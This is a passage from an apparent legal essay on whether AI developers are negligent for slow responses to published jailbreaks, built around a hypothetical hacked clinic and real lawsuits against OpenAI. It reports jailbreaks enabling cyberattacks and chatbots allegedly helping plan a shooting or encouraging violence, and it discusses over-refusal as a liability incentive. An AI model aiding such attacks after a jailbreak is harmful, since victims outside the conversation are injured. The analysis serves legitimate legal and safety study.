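| 0.02% | All | $25,000 a day | $48,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 40% | $25,000 a day | $192,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 40% | $5,000 a day | $192,000 | $140,000 | No |

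If the filter works perfectly, the break-even point is a 0.125% daily chance of a cyberattack. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. Two honest experts could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, as the first two rows of the table do. So a jury is unlikely to decide the case by this calculation, and judges usually tell jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

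The formula still helps show what evidence matters. The bottom two rows differ only in how many harmless requests the filter blocks, so a developer that can write a narrow filter has less excuse for waiting, even if attackers will soon find a way around it. The patient's lawyers should ask for the developer's own test results on how many harmless requests the filter blocks and how soon attackers can get around it, and for any severity rating the developer gave the jailbreak.

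The two sides would also disagree about what to count. The burden should include what users lose when the filter refuses harmless requests, as well as the developer's own expenses. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it accounts for an AI model's benefits to people other than its developer. The $30 million loss should cover everyone the jailbreak put at risk, not just this patient. But if $20 million of it were lost business income, the developer could argue for excluding that part, since the economic-loss rule usually prevents people from recovering it. The benefit of an early filter would then fall to $160,000, and waiting would be reasonable again. The patient would reply that a careful company doesn't ignore a loss merely because the victims can't sue for it.

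To avoid hindsight bias, the jury should also use the odds as they looked between day 2 and day 6.

### Deadlines a court might borrow

Since the formula gives unstable answers, both sides will look for a number that someone else has already set. Several rules contain one, including a June 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency; PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards; and Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of digital products. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier AI models, the most powerful ones.

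| Rule | Who must comply | Time allowed | Fix or report | Does it cover jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directive BOD 26-04 | US civilian federal agencies, from 7 December 2026 | 3 days for the most dangerous flaws, up to 60 for others; the least urgent wait for an upgrade | Fix | No |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle card data | One month from a patch's release, for critical flaws | Fix | No |
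| Cyber Essentials | Organisations that want the certificate | 14 days from a fix's release, for critical and high-risk flaws | Fix | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of digital products sold in the EU, since September 2026 | 24 hours for an early warning about a flaw under active attack, 72 hours for details | Report | Unclear |
| Cyber Resilience Act, repairs | The same makers, from December 2027 | "Without delay" | Fix | Unclear |
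| SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report | Only in extreme cases |
| RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report | Probably only in extreme cases |

The patient's lawyers will be most tempted to cite the three-day deadline in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). The directive makes an agency consider whether a vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. If the first three are true and the attack gives total control, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check for signs of a break-in. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws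 within three days* reports that only 1% of the vulnerabilities at one large agency were that urgent, while 60% could wait for the next scheduled upgrade.

The directive doesn't cover jailbreaks. CISA's list identifies flaws in particular pieces of software by their standard catalogue numbers, and jailbreaks don't normally have one. The directive also doesn't generally bind private companies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and warns against treating them as a schedule for everyone. The warning is sensible, though Wiley's clients include companies that would prefer not to face a three-day deadline in court.

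Some companies will have to meet these deadlines anyway. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is making its equivalent rules compulsory from 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. A developer that sells its model through a certified service might have three days to deal with a serious flaw in its servers, but no deadline for dealing with a jailbreak of the model running on them. A plaintiff could use that contrast against the developer.

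A bigger problem with borrowing deadlines from CISA, PCI DSS or Cyber Essentials is that they apply to installing a fix that already exists. Wiley makes this point about the three-day limit in its alert. A developer facing a new jailbreak first has to create the fix. Once the clinic's developer had a tested filter, waiting two weeks to switch it on would be hard to defend, but these rules don't show how long it could take to write one.

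The Cyber Resilience Act applies to those who write the fix, but its repair duty sets no number of days, so a court would still have to decide what was reasonable. The Act covers products with digital elements, including any remote processing they need to work. A downloaded chatbot app might therefore bring the developer's servers under the Act, while a chatbot that people use only through a website probably falls outside it. Whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability" under the Act seems to be undecided.

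The two state AI laws set no deadline for fixes. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The attack on the clinic meets neither condition. The law separately covers injuries from stolen model files or from loss of control over a model, but a jailbreak by an ordinary user involves neither.

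New York is stricter about speed. According to the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. IRMI notes that the attorney general enforces the Act and that private individuals can't sue under it. Both states' legislatures declared that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A patient could quote that declaration to support a duty of care, but it doesn't specify how quickly a developer must act.

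Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can by itself prove carelessness. None of these rules seems likely to let the clinic's patient prove it that way. At most, they are evidence of what people in related fields regard as prompt. If these limits applied, the developer's ten days from the report would meet the 14-day and one-month limits but miss the three-day limit by a week. The three-day limit seems less appropriate before day 6 if nobody was yet known to have used the jailbreak, because known exploitation is one of CISA's four tests.

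### Custom and company promises

The developer might argue that it was no slower than its competitors. Hand dealt with a similar defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges off New Jersey when a gale sank two of the barges. With working radios, the tugs' crews would have heard a weather warning in time to take shelter. Only one shipping line routinely fitted its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had followed the usual practice.

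Hand upheld the finding against the tugs. Reliable radios were cheap, and he thought that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. He accepted that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required".

Patching habits show why courts keep the power to set the standard of care. Paubox, citing Verizon's annual data breach report, puts the median time for fixing known exploited vulnerabilities at 43 days and says organisations fully fixed only 26% of them. If ordinary companies set the standard, a defendant could leave a vulnerability unfixed for six weeks while criminals were known to be exploiting it.

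AI developers can't yet cite an industry custom for fixing jailbreaks, even an inadequate one, because none appears to publish its fix times. The patient could try to establish the industry's practice by having engineers from several companies testify. If one developer usually blocked posted jailbreaks within two days, that would show that a two-day fix was possible, much as one line's use of radios in 1928 showed that carrying them was possible. Differences between the developers' models and safeguards would still matter.

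Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers like doctors, who are liable only if they depart from an established professional custom. That would help developers considerably while no such custom exists. Choi argues that this approach leaves room for different methods while the field is changing quickly, and that courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct. Leaving a detailed report unread for a week might count as such conduct. But the standard looks too generous to developers on response times. Doctors belong to a profession with a long record of treating patients, while outsiders can see little of the AI industry's custom on fix times.

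A company's own commitments may be the most useful evidence. If the clinic's developer had an internal rule to block serious public jailbreaks within 72 hours, the patient could use it to show the jury that the company thought this achievable. Courts generally treat such a rule as evidence rather than as the legal standard, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to write weaker rules. The developer could fairly explain that its target was ambitious, but it could not fairly claim that it had never considered how quickly to respond.

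SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially misleading statements about their compliance. A deadline for fixes in that framework would therefore have legal force. But the framework only has to address catastrophic risks, so a company could leave ordinary jailbreaks out of it.

Government standards for AI safety could eventually give courts more specific guidance. Choi thinks useful standards could help courts decide what is unreasonable, and that complying with them would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. If a standard set a deadline for fixing jailbreaks, a company that had agreed to follow it but missed the deadline would have trouble arguing that the deadline was unreasonable. The standard would be weaker evidence against a developer whose delay came before it existed.

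### Lessons from data-breach suits

Data-breach cases give a better idea of how judges react when a company leaves a known flaw open. The most famous involves the credit bureau Equifax. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used program, announced a critical flaw and released a patch. Equifax's security staff passed on the warning, and company policy required a fix within 48 hours, but Equifax left one of its public-facing systems unpatched. Attackers had access from May until late July and took the personal data of about 147 million people.

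In January 2019 a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss the consumers' negligence claim against Equifax. The judge thought their allegations that Equifax knew of the danger and ignored warnings were enough to establish a duty of care. Equifax settled that year, so no jury decided how long it could reasonably have taken to fix the problem.

The ruling is less secure than people often assume, because a few months later Georgia's Supreme Court held in another case that state law imposes no general duty to protect other people's personal information. Federal courts have since allowed some Georgia data-breach claims on narrower grounds. The clinic's patient can argue for a duty more easily because the injury was physical. But the Equifax consumers had the advantage that Equifax held their data, whereas the AI developer had never dealt with the patient.

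Equifax also had a finished patch and about two months to install it, while the clinic's developer had no patch and four days from the report. The two cases would be much more similar if the developer had written a filter on day 3 and left it waiting for a routine approval meeting on day 12.

Progress Software had hardly any time to react to the attack that led to the MOVEit litigation. In late May 2023 a criminal group began using a flaw that Progress didn't know about in MOVEit, its file-transfer program, and stole data from thousands of organisations. Progress released a patch within days. A faster patch could have prevented little of the theft, so the plaintiffs concentrated on what Progress had done earlier. They alleged that the flaw was of a familiar type and that competent testing would have found it. In 2025 the federal judge in Boston handling the suits let negligence claims against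 Progress go forward.

As MOVEit shows, a prompt fix protects a developer from the claim that it responded too slowly, but a plaintiff can still challenge the design and testing that came before. A company can also face a claim for failing to fix a flaw it didn't create, as Equifax did over Apache Struts. Both decisions came early in the cases, when the judges assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so they show which arguments can reach discovery rather than which ones win.

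### Interim steps

A developer that needs ten days for a proper fix can make interim changes to its model. Similarly, FedRAMP's rules let a cloud provider first reduce a flaw's danger, for instance by making it unreachable from the internet, and a full repair may then be unnecessary. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the same flexibility in the federal directive, where taking a system off the internet can change the deadline. A court that took this approach would focus on when the developer reduced the risk to a tolerable level, which could be well before day 12.

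Anthropic's classifiers already block some probably harmless requests as a precaution, and Anthropic says it can adjust this safety margin. A developer could widen such a margin for a week while engineers work on a more precise fix, then narrow it again. This is roughly the emergency filter in the calculation, which costs $25,000 a day in wrongly blocked requests.

A developer could limit the riskiest kinds of help to users it has vetted. Anthropic already expects Fable 5 to refuse work such as developing exploits until the company can better restrict access to known good actors. Suspending accounts that submit the published jailbreak prompt would take little effort, although an attacker may open another account.

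Warnings are usually the weakest of these measures, since clinics can't do much about somebody jailbreaking a chatbot. But if the developer saw people using the jailbreak to attack a particular hospital program, it could warn that program's maker, which could then alert the hospitals. The developer could also share the jailbreak privately with rival developers whose models might have the same weakness.

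Suspending the whole model is the most effective step and normally the hardest to justify. With the earlier invented odds, each day offline would avoid an expected loss of $60,000, so a shutdown that cost the company and its users $2 million a day would cost far more than it saved. But if the chance of the $30 million loss rose to 10% a day, perhaps because criminals had started using the jailbreak on hospitals, the expected loss would be $3 million a day and a shutdown would be reasonable. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a shutdown is at least technically possible.

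The clinic has a more promising argument in the lack of any interim step before day 6 than in the date of the final fix. A jury might well accept that a careful classifier takes ten days to develop. If the jailbreak gave real help with an attack, the jury would probably be less patient with a developer that had a working prompt on day 2 and did nothing for the next four days.

### Open-weight models

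The developer of an open-weight model can't take most of these steps, because it has no control over the copies people have downloaded. A court would have to ask instead whether releasing the model was reasonable.

The *Carroll Towing* formula can still help with open-weight models, but the calculation changes. A hosted developer that fixes a jailbreak on day 12 has run the risk for 12 days. An open-weight developer has to consider the risk for as long as people keep using the model. At the hypothetical rate of $60,000 a day, one year comes to about $22 million. The burden is what the world loses if the developer holds the model back, delays it or offers it only through its own servers. That loss can be large, because researchers and small companies rely on open models that they can study and run cheaply.

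The developer should count only the danger that its own release adds. If attackers can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, one more may change very little. This argument works best for a model that is less capable than others already available. The developer of the most capable open model yet can't rely on it, and a jury might expect much more testing before release. Without this limit, every developer could excuse its own release by pointing to somebody else's.

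Developers have to test more than the release-day model. Ramakrishnan notes that modest extra training can make a model much better at a task, and that people may discover the best ways to draw out its abilities only after it is public. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of making safeguards survive tampering. A reasonable developer would therefore try to remove the model's safeguards itself and measure what an attacker would get. It might also limit access at first, so that it can stop there if the results are worse than expected. A developer that did all this and found little danger would have a good defence, even if someone later used the model to hurt a patient.

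The duty to warn after release may fit open-weight models better than hosted ones. Many people use open models through cloud companies that run copies for them. The developer can often identify the larger of these companies, which can act on a warning by adding a classifier or replacing the model with a safer version. Those are close to the conditions in Section 10, though a court would first have to accept that someone who gives a model away is a commercial distributor of a product. A warning would not stop an attacker running a copy at home. No court appears to have decided what an open-weight developer owes to people hurt through its model, at release or afterwards.

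## Whether the developer's delay caused the harm

Even if a jury decides that the clinic's developer should have had an emergency filter running by day 4, the patient still has to prove that the filter would have prevented the injury. The developer will answer that the attacker would have managed without this jailbreak by using other tools, which is an argument about but-for cause, and that a criminal is to blame, which is an argument about scope of liability. The patient will probably find the first argument harder to beat, although the second may sound stronger.

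### The same week with a filter

To prove causation, the patient must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury, not just that the attacker used the model. Ramakrishnan notes that scholars sometimes call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation". Here the careless part was leaving the jailbreak open after day 4, so the jurors have to decide whether the attacker would still have hurt the patient on day 6 if a filter had been running from day 4.

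Whether the delay caused the harm depends heavily on the date by which reasonable care required a filter. If that date was day 7, the attack came first and the delay did not cause the harm, even if waiting until day 12 to fix the problem looks bad.

California jurors instead decide whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian cites this test and expects causation to decide the negligence claims against OpenAI. The state's standard instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the test is usually harder to satisfy than the phrase suggests.

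### What else the attacker could have used

If the developer had blocked the posted prompt, the stranger could realistically have reworked it, looked for another jailbreak, switched to another model or used ordinary hacking tools. FAR.AI estimated that a universal hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24, and the UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models were only months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. Criminals were breaking into hospital networks long before chatbots existed.

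But evidence that substitutes existed doesn't settle what this attacker would have done. An attacker who could have written the attack code unaided may have used the model only to save time, while one who copied the post word for word may not have known what to do once the jailbreak stopped working. The developer's logs are the best evidence on this. The patient's case looks good if the attacker sought the same help before day 0 and didn't get it, but poor if the attacker succeeded with a different technique on day 5. What the attacker did after day 12 could matter too, since someone who moved to a rival's model then would probably have done so a week earlier if the jailbreak had stopped working then.

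Capability gain is closely related to this question. Anthropic's draft severity scale puts a jailbreak at level 0 if existing tools or weaker models can do the same work, and a patient hurt through such a jailbreak would normally have a very weak causal claim. But the severity rating covers attackers in general, while a lawsuit concerns a particular attacker. A jailbreak that adds nothing for an expert may have been what enabled a novice who couldn't operate professional tools to cause the harm.

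An attacker's gain from a jailbreak also shrinks with time. A jailbreak of the most capable model on the market may offer help that nothing else provides, but add little six months later. The developer of the leading model is therefore in the weakest position to argue that the attacker had alternatives. If it advertised its model as the best at security work, it may also have to explain that claim.

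The patient might also argue that, even if the attacker would have found another tool, the search might have taken two days, and an attack on day 8 would have hurt somebody else. That arguably satisfies the but-for test, but courts distrust this kind of reasoning. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram in Pennsylvania. The tram would have been elsewhere at a lawful speed, but the court did not treat the speeding as a legal cause, because speed doesn't make trees more likely to fall on trams. Similarly, a filter that only changes the date of an attack doesn't make patients safer. The argument is stronger if the clinic could have used the two days, for instance because it was due to replace the vulnerable system on day 7.

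### A careless developer that owes nothing

In one version of the invented figures for the clinic case, a narrow filter prevents 40% of misuse and costs less than the loss it avoids, so a reasonable developer would have used it. If nothing distinguishes this attacker from the others who used the jailbreak, the chance that the filter would have saved the patient is also 40%. The patient must show that this chance was more than 50% to recover damages, and so recovers nothing even though the developer was careless.

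A filter can work well and still produce a figure this low. Say it had an 80% chance of blocking the stranger's request, and half of the attackers it blocked would have found another way in:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The patient would easily prove that the filter would have blocked the request, but could still fail to prove that it would have prevented the injury.

The result looks worse across many cases. If ten clinics suffered attacks in the same circumstances, the filter would have prevented about four of the attacks. Nobody can tell which four, so all ten clinics lose their claims. With a filter that prevents 60% of attacks, all ten would win, although about four would have suffered an attack anyway.

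### Compensation for a lost chance

Some courts have dealt with this problem in medical cases by compensating the patient for the lost chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but the Washington Supreme Court let his family's claim go to a jury.

The Massachusetts high court explained how to calculate damages in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), where a doctor missed a patient's stomach cancer. The jury valued the death at $875,000 and found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival before the doctor's negligence, so the award for the lost chance was $328,125. If the injury to the clinic's patient were worth $2 million, the same method would give 40% of that, or $800,000.

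The lost-chance rule probably won't help the clinic's patient. The Massachusetts court expressly limited its decision to medical malpractice, and most courts that accept lost-chance claims have done the same. A doctor takes on a patient to improve the patient's odds, but the AI developer never undertook anything for the clinic's patient. Medicine also has survival statistics, while nobody appears to have measured how many criminals give up when a filter stops them. Developers can measure only how many reworked prompts the filter stops.

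A few older cases outside medicine were more generous to plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a sailor fell overboard and his shipmates noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain didn't try to rescue him. A federal appeals court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have found him alive. But a captain has a responsibility for the crew's safety that an AI developer doesn't have for a stranger's.

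### Shifting the burden of proof

A court can also keep the usual standard and make the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. Nobody saw them drown. The Supreme Court of California made the motel prove that its violation hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A patient could use that reasoning against a developer that kept no logs, or deleted them after it should have expected a lawsuit.

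*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is more useful where logs exist but don't show whether the delay caused the harm. A naval hospital had told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. The clinic's patient could make the same argument about the developer's failure to fix a hacking jailbreak.

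Ramakrishnan considers Calabresi's wording especially friendly to plaintiffs, but finds that courts often require less proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless and the plaintiff has gathered the available evidence. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that an AI model may have made possible. Without such leniency, a judge might have little basis for sending that case to a jury.

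This would help the patient reach a jury, which would give them much more leverage in settlement talks, but it wouldn't guarantee a win. Experts in *Zuchowicz* had largely ruled out other causes of the disease, whereas the developer can easily name other tools that would have worked for the attacker.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women injured by the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't identify which manufacturer's pills their mothers had taken. This approach fits hosted models poorly, since the logs usually show which model the attacker used. The identification problem does arise with open-weight models, but they differ from one another far more than DES pills did.

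Ramakrishnan sees a perverse incentive in requiring victims to prove causation. Victims will find it harder to prove that an attacker used a particular open-weight model than to prove the use of a hosted one, so the requirement rewards developers for releasing open weights, the riskier option. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may find it careless to choose the riskier option without a good reason.

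### If every developer blames the others

The argument from substitutes has an obvious flaw if every developer can use it. Suppose three developers all leave known jailbreaks open for weeks. An attacker uses the first company's model, and the company argues that either of the other two would have worked just as well. Each rival could make the same argument in its own case, so none of the three would pay damages even though all of them were careless.

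American law has exceptions for cases that look similar, but they don't quite fit this one. When two careless fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts treat both as causes. But the rivals' models contributed nothing to the attack on the clinic. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit his eye. Because nobody knew who had fired the shot, the California court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. In the clinic case, everybody knows which model the attacker used.

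The patient's best reply is that a careless company shouldn't be able to rely on what somebody else's carelessness would have done. The House of Lords accepted something like this in *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002), a case about airliners that Iraq seized when it invaded Kuwait. The court rejected Iraqi Airways' argument that the Iraqi government would have kept the planes from their owner anyway. But that was a claim for taking property, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and an American judge might not extend it to a slow response to a jailbreak.

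If a developer argues that the attacker would have used another tool anyway, a sensible court could consider what that tool was. If any free vulnerability scanner would have done the same job, making the developer pay would protect nobody. If the only substitute was a rival's equally neglected model, the argument is much less attractive, and the court would have good reason to shift the burden of proof to the developer. Some developers will also find the argument hard to support with evidence. FAR.AI broke one model with very few resources and found no universal jailbreak for two others, so the developer of the weak model can't plausibly say that a novice it had blocked would have switched to those two. It would have to point to open-weight models instead.

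### When the attacker's crime is no excuse

If the patient proves but-for cause, the developer will argue that the attacker's deliberate crime broke the causal chain between the delay and the injury. Judges once accepted this argument readily. Under Section 449 of the second Restatement of Torts, a crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The third Restatement reaches much the same result by limiting liability to harms that came from the risks that made the conduct careless.

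In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers working at a Buffalo school stole chemicals from a poorly secured laboratory and left them in some bushes, where an eight-year-old boy found them and burned himself badly. New York's highest court held the school board liable despite the theft, because theft was one of the risks the board should have guarded against.

*Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003) had the opposite outcome. A tyre failed on a Nebraska road at night, and a man found the stranded driver and murdered her. Her parents sued the makers of the car and the tyre, but the state's supreme court held that the murder broke the chain of causation. Carmakers want sound tyres to prevent crashes, and protecting drivers from murderers is at most a side benefit.

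A safeguard against hacking is much more like a lock on a chemistry store than a tyre, because its only purpose is to stop people from misusing the model. A developer that carelessly leaves a hole in it can therefore hardly call the misuse an outside event.

According to *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable. But some in practice require it to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse liability even then. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect AI cases to divide the states much as gun cases have.

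### Gun and platform cases

Developers will rely on the gun cases. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had carelessly supplied an illegal market. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty. It worried about limitless liability and stressed how many distributors, dealers, later owners and thieves might stand between a manufacturer and a shooting. The developer of a hosted model has no such intermediaries, because its own servers responded to the attacker. An open-weight developer is much closer to Beretta's position.

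Policy also matters. A comment in the third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, suggests that judges should review claims over ordinary retail sales of cars and guns before any jury hears them, since some buyers will always misuse what they buy. A judge could treat selling access to a chatbot the same way, but would find it harder to treat ignoring a report about a particular jailbreak as ordinary retailing.

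Two recent Supreme Court decisions also went against the plaintiffs, but neither applied the ordinary law of negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a victim of an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They sued under a federal anti-terrorism statute that makes companies liable if they knowingly give substantial assistance to such an attack. The Court unanimously held that failing to remove the group's accounts was not enough. It also noted that the family had identified no duty for such companies to cut off customers who use their services for illicit purposes.

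Developers will certainly cite that remark. The patient can answer that a negligence claim doesn't require knowing assistance. The model was also much more closely connected to the crime than the platforms were in *Taamneh*. The clinic's attacker used the model for the attack that injured the patient, while the family in *Taamneh* did not allege that the attackers had used the platforms to plan theirs.

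In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun companies over weapons that reached its drug cartels. Many of its claims were for negligence, but a 2005 federal statute bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that others commit with their products. Mexico invoked an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws, alleging that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously found the allegations too weak. It did not decide the companies' other argument, that their conduct was too remote from the cartels' violence to be a proximate cause.

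AI developers appear to have no federal immunity comparable to the gun industry's. So *Smith & Wesson* may help a developer accused of aiding and abetting a hacker, but it has little effect on the patient's ordinary negligence claim. The decision may also encourage developers to ask Congress for a similar immunity statute.

### The Florida State University suits

The best current test of these arguments is the litigation over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, student Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder, ABC News reports in *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal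 campus attack* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

According to Claims Journal (2026), Joshi's suit alleges that over several months Ikner discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT, asked how lethal his weapons were, and asked when the student union was busiest. It also alleges that ChatGPT did not flag or escalate the conversations. The suit claims defective design and seeks compensatory and punitive damages.

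The reported allegations do not involve a jailbreak. ChatGPT allegedly answered ordinary questions, and the plaintiffs argue that its safeguards should have detected where those questions were leading. The suits may therefore settle much about a developer's liability to strangers for a user's crime, including causation, without deciding what the developer owes after someone publishes a way around its safeguards.

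PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* quotes OpenAI's statement to reporters that ChatGPT had given facts "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". This is the argument from substitutes, and it seems strong for a question about when a student union is busy. But Joshi also says that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone that the police might be needed. A search engine's ability to answer the same questions has no bearing on whether such an alert would have prevented the shooting. For that claim, Joshi would have to show that somebody would have read the alert and acted in time.

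OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's two main arguments: it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan, and it had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The widow of one victim has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

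The clinic's developer could say just as truthfully that it knew nothing of the stranger's plan, but that would help it less. Predicting which of many millions of users will commit a murder is very hard and carries a serious risk of reporting innocent people to the police. A developer doesn't have to identify anyone to block a prompt that somebody has already sent it.

### Three kinds of plaintiff

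A court's reasoning about one kind of injured person won't necessarily carry over to another.

| Who is hurt | Example | What the model allegedly contributed | Main difficulty on causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | *Raine* | Encouragement and information | The user might have done it anyway |
| Somebody the user attacks in person | The Florida State University suits | Information, and no alert | An alert might not have stopped the attack |
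| Somebody hurt by an attack at a distance | The clinic's patient | Technical skill | The attacker might have used another tool |

A federal judge has already noted one such difference. A man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence, and her estate is suing OpenAI in state court while his is suing in federal court. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed or paused until the state case was resolved. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* records that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal claims. One reason, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew of, and it may know different things about self-harm and about harm to others.

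The availability of other chatbots matters most in the case of the clinic's patient. The hacker had already decided to attack somebody and only needed the means, and people in that position tend to keep looking. The availability of other chatbots is a poor excuse if a chatbot talked a troubled man into violence he would never otherwise have considered.

The patient has advantages too. OpenAI can argue in *Raine* that Adam misused the product and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, but the clinic's developer can't make similar arguments about a patient who never used its model.

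People whom a user threatens directly can sometimes act before anyone gets hurt. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her, and the judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The clinic's patient couldn't have sought such an order because the patient didn't know the attacker existed.

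### Liability for misuse without fault

Some scholars would avoid part of this difficulty by making developers strictly liable, so that the patient wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan opposes this for misuse, and gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties somebody's crypto wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft just because its model taught well. Since developers would pay for every misuse but receive only part of the benefit of every good answer, they would make their models refuse more, including when somebody asks about a safe dose of medicine.

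Supporters of strict liability, including Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, reply that governments can subsidize socially useful activities. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer handles a particular risky request, because the developer would receive the money either way and refusing would still be safer. A subsidy precise enough to change that would take a great deal of expertise to run.

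Strict liability could instead cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges would accept this, since they have generally refused to apply such rules to people who sell dangerous things, including guns. The third Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and using powerful hacking models may soon be common. Deciding whether finding flaws in complicated code is abnormally dangerous would also depend on the same judgments about risk and benefit that negligence law already requires.

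Ramakrishnan still rejects the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse, calling it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". Ramakrishnan doesn't say exactly how far liability should go, and thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early.

According to Ramakrishnan, Weil replies that negligence law is too narrow because it covers precautions a developer skipped, but not the decision to release a model that no precaution could make safe. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), where Pennsylvania's highest court held that selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use can be negligent. The dispute matters less for published jailbreaks, because the patient can usually name the precaution the developer skipped.

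Weil's other argument applies much better to the clinic. It is often nearly impossible to prove what a skipped precaution would have achieved, so Weil would stop requiring that proof. Ramakrishnan relies on courts to relax the requirement, as Judge Calabresi did, but a patient can't be sure of getting a judge who will.

Strict liability would simplify the 40% case because the patient would no longer have to prove what a filter on day 4 would have done. The 80% would therefore drop out of the calculation. But the patient would still have to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. If exactly half of such attackers would have succeeded with another model or ordinary tools, the claim would still fail, because a 50% probability does not meet the more-likely-than-not standard.

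## The European rules on liability without fault for software

If the clinic were in Germany, the patient could soon sue without alleging that anyone had been careless. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly covers software.

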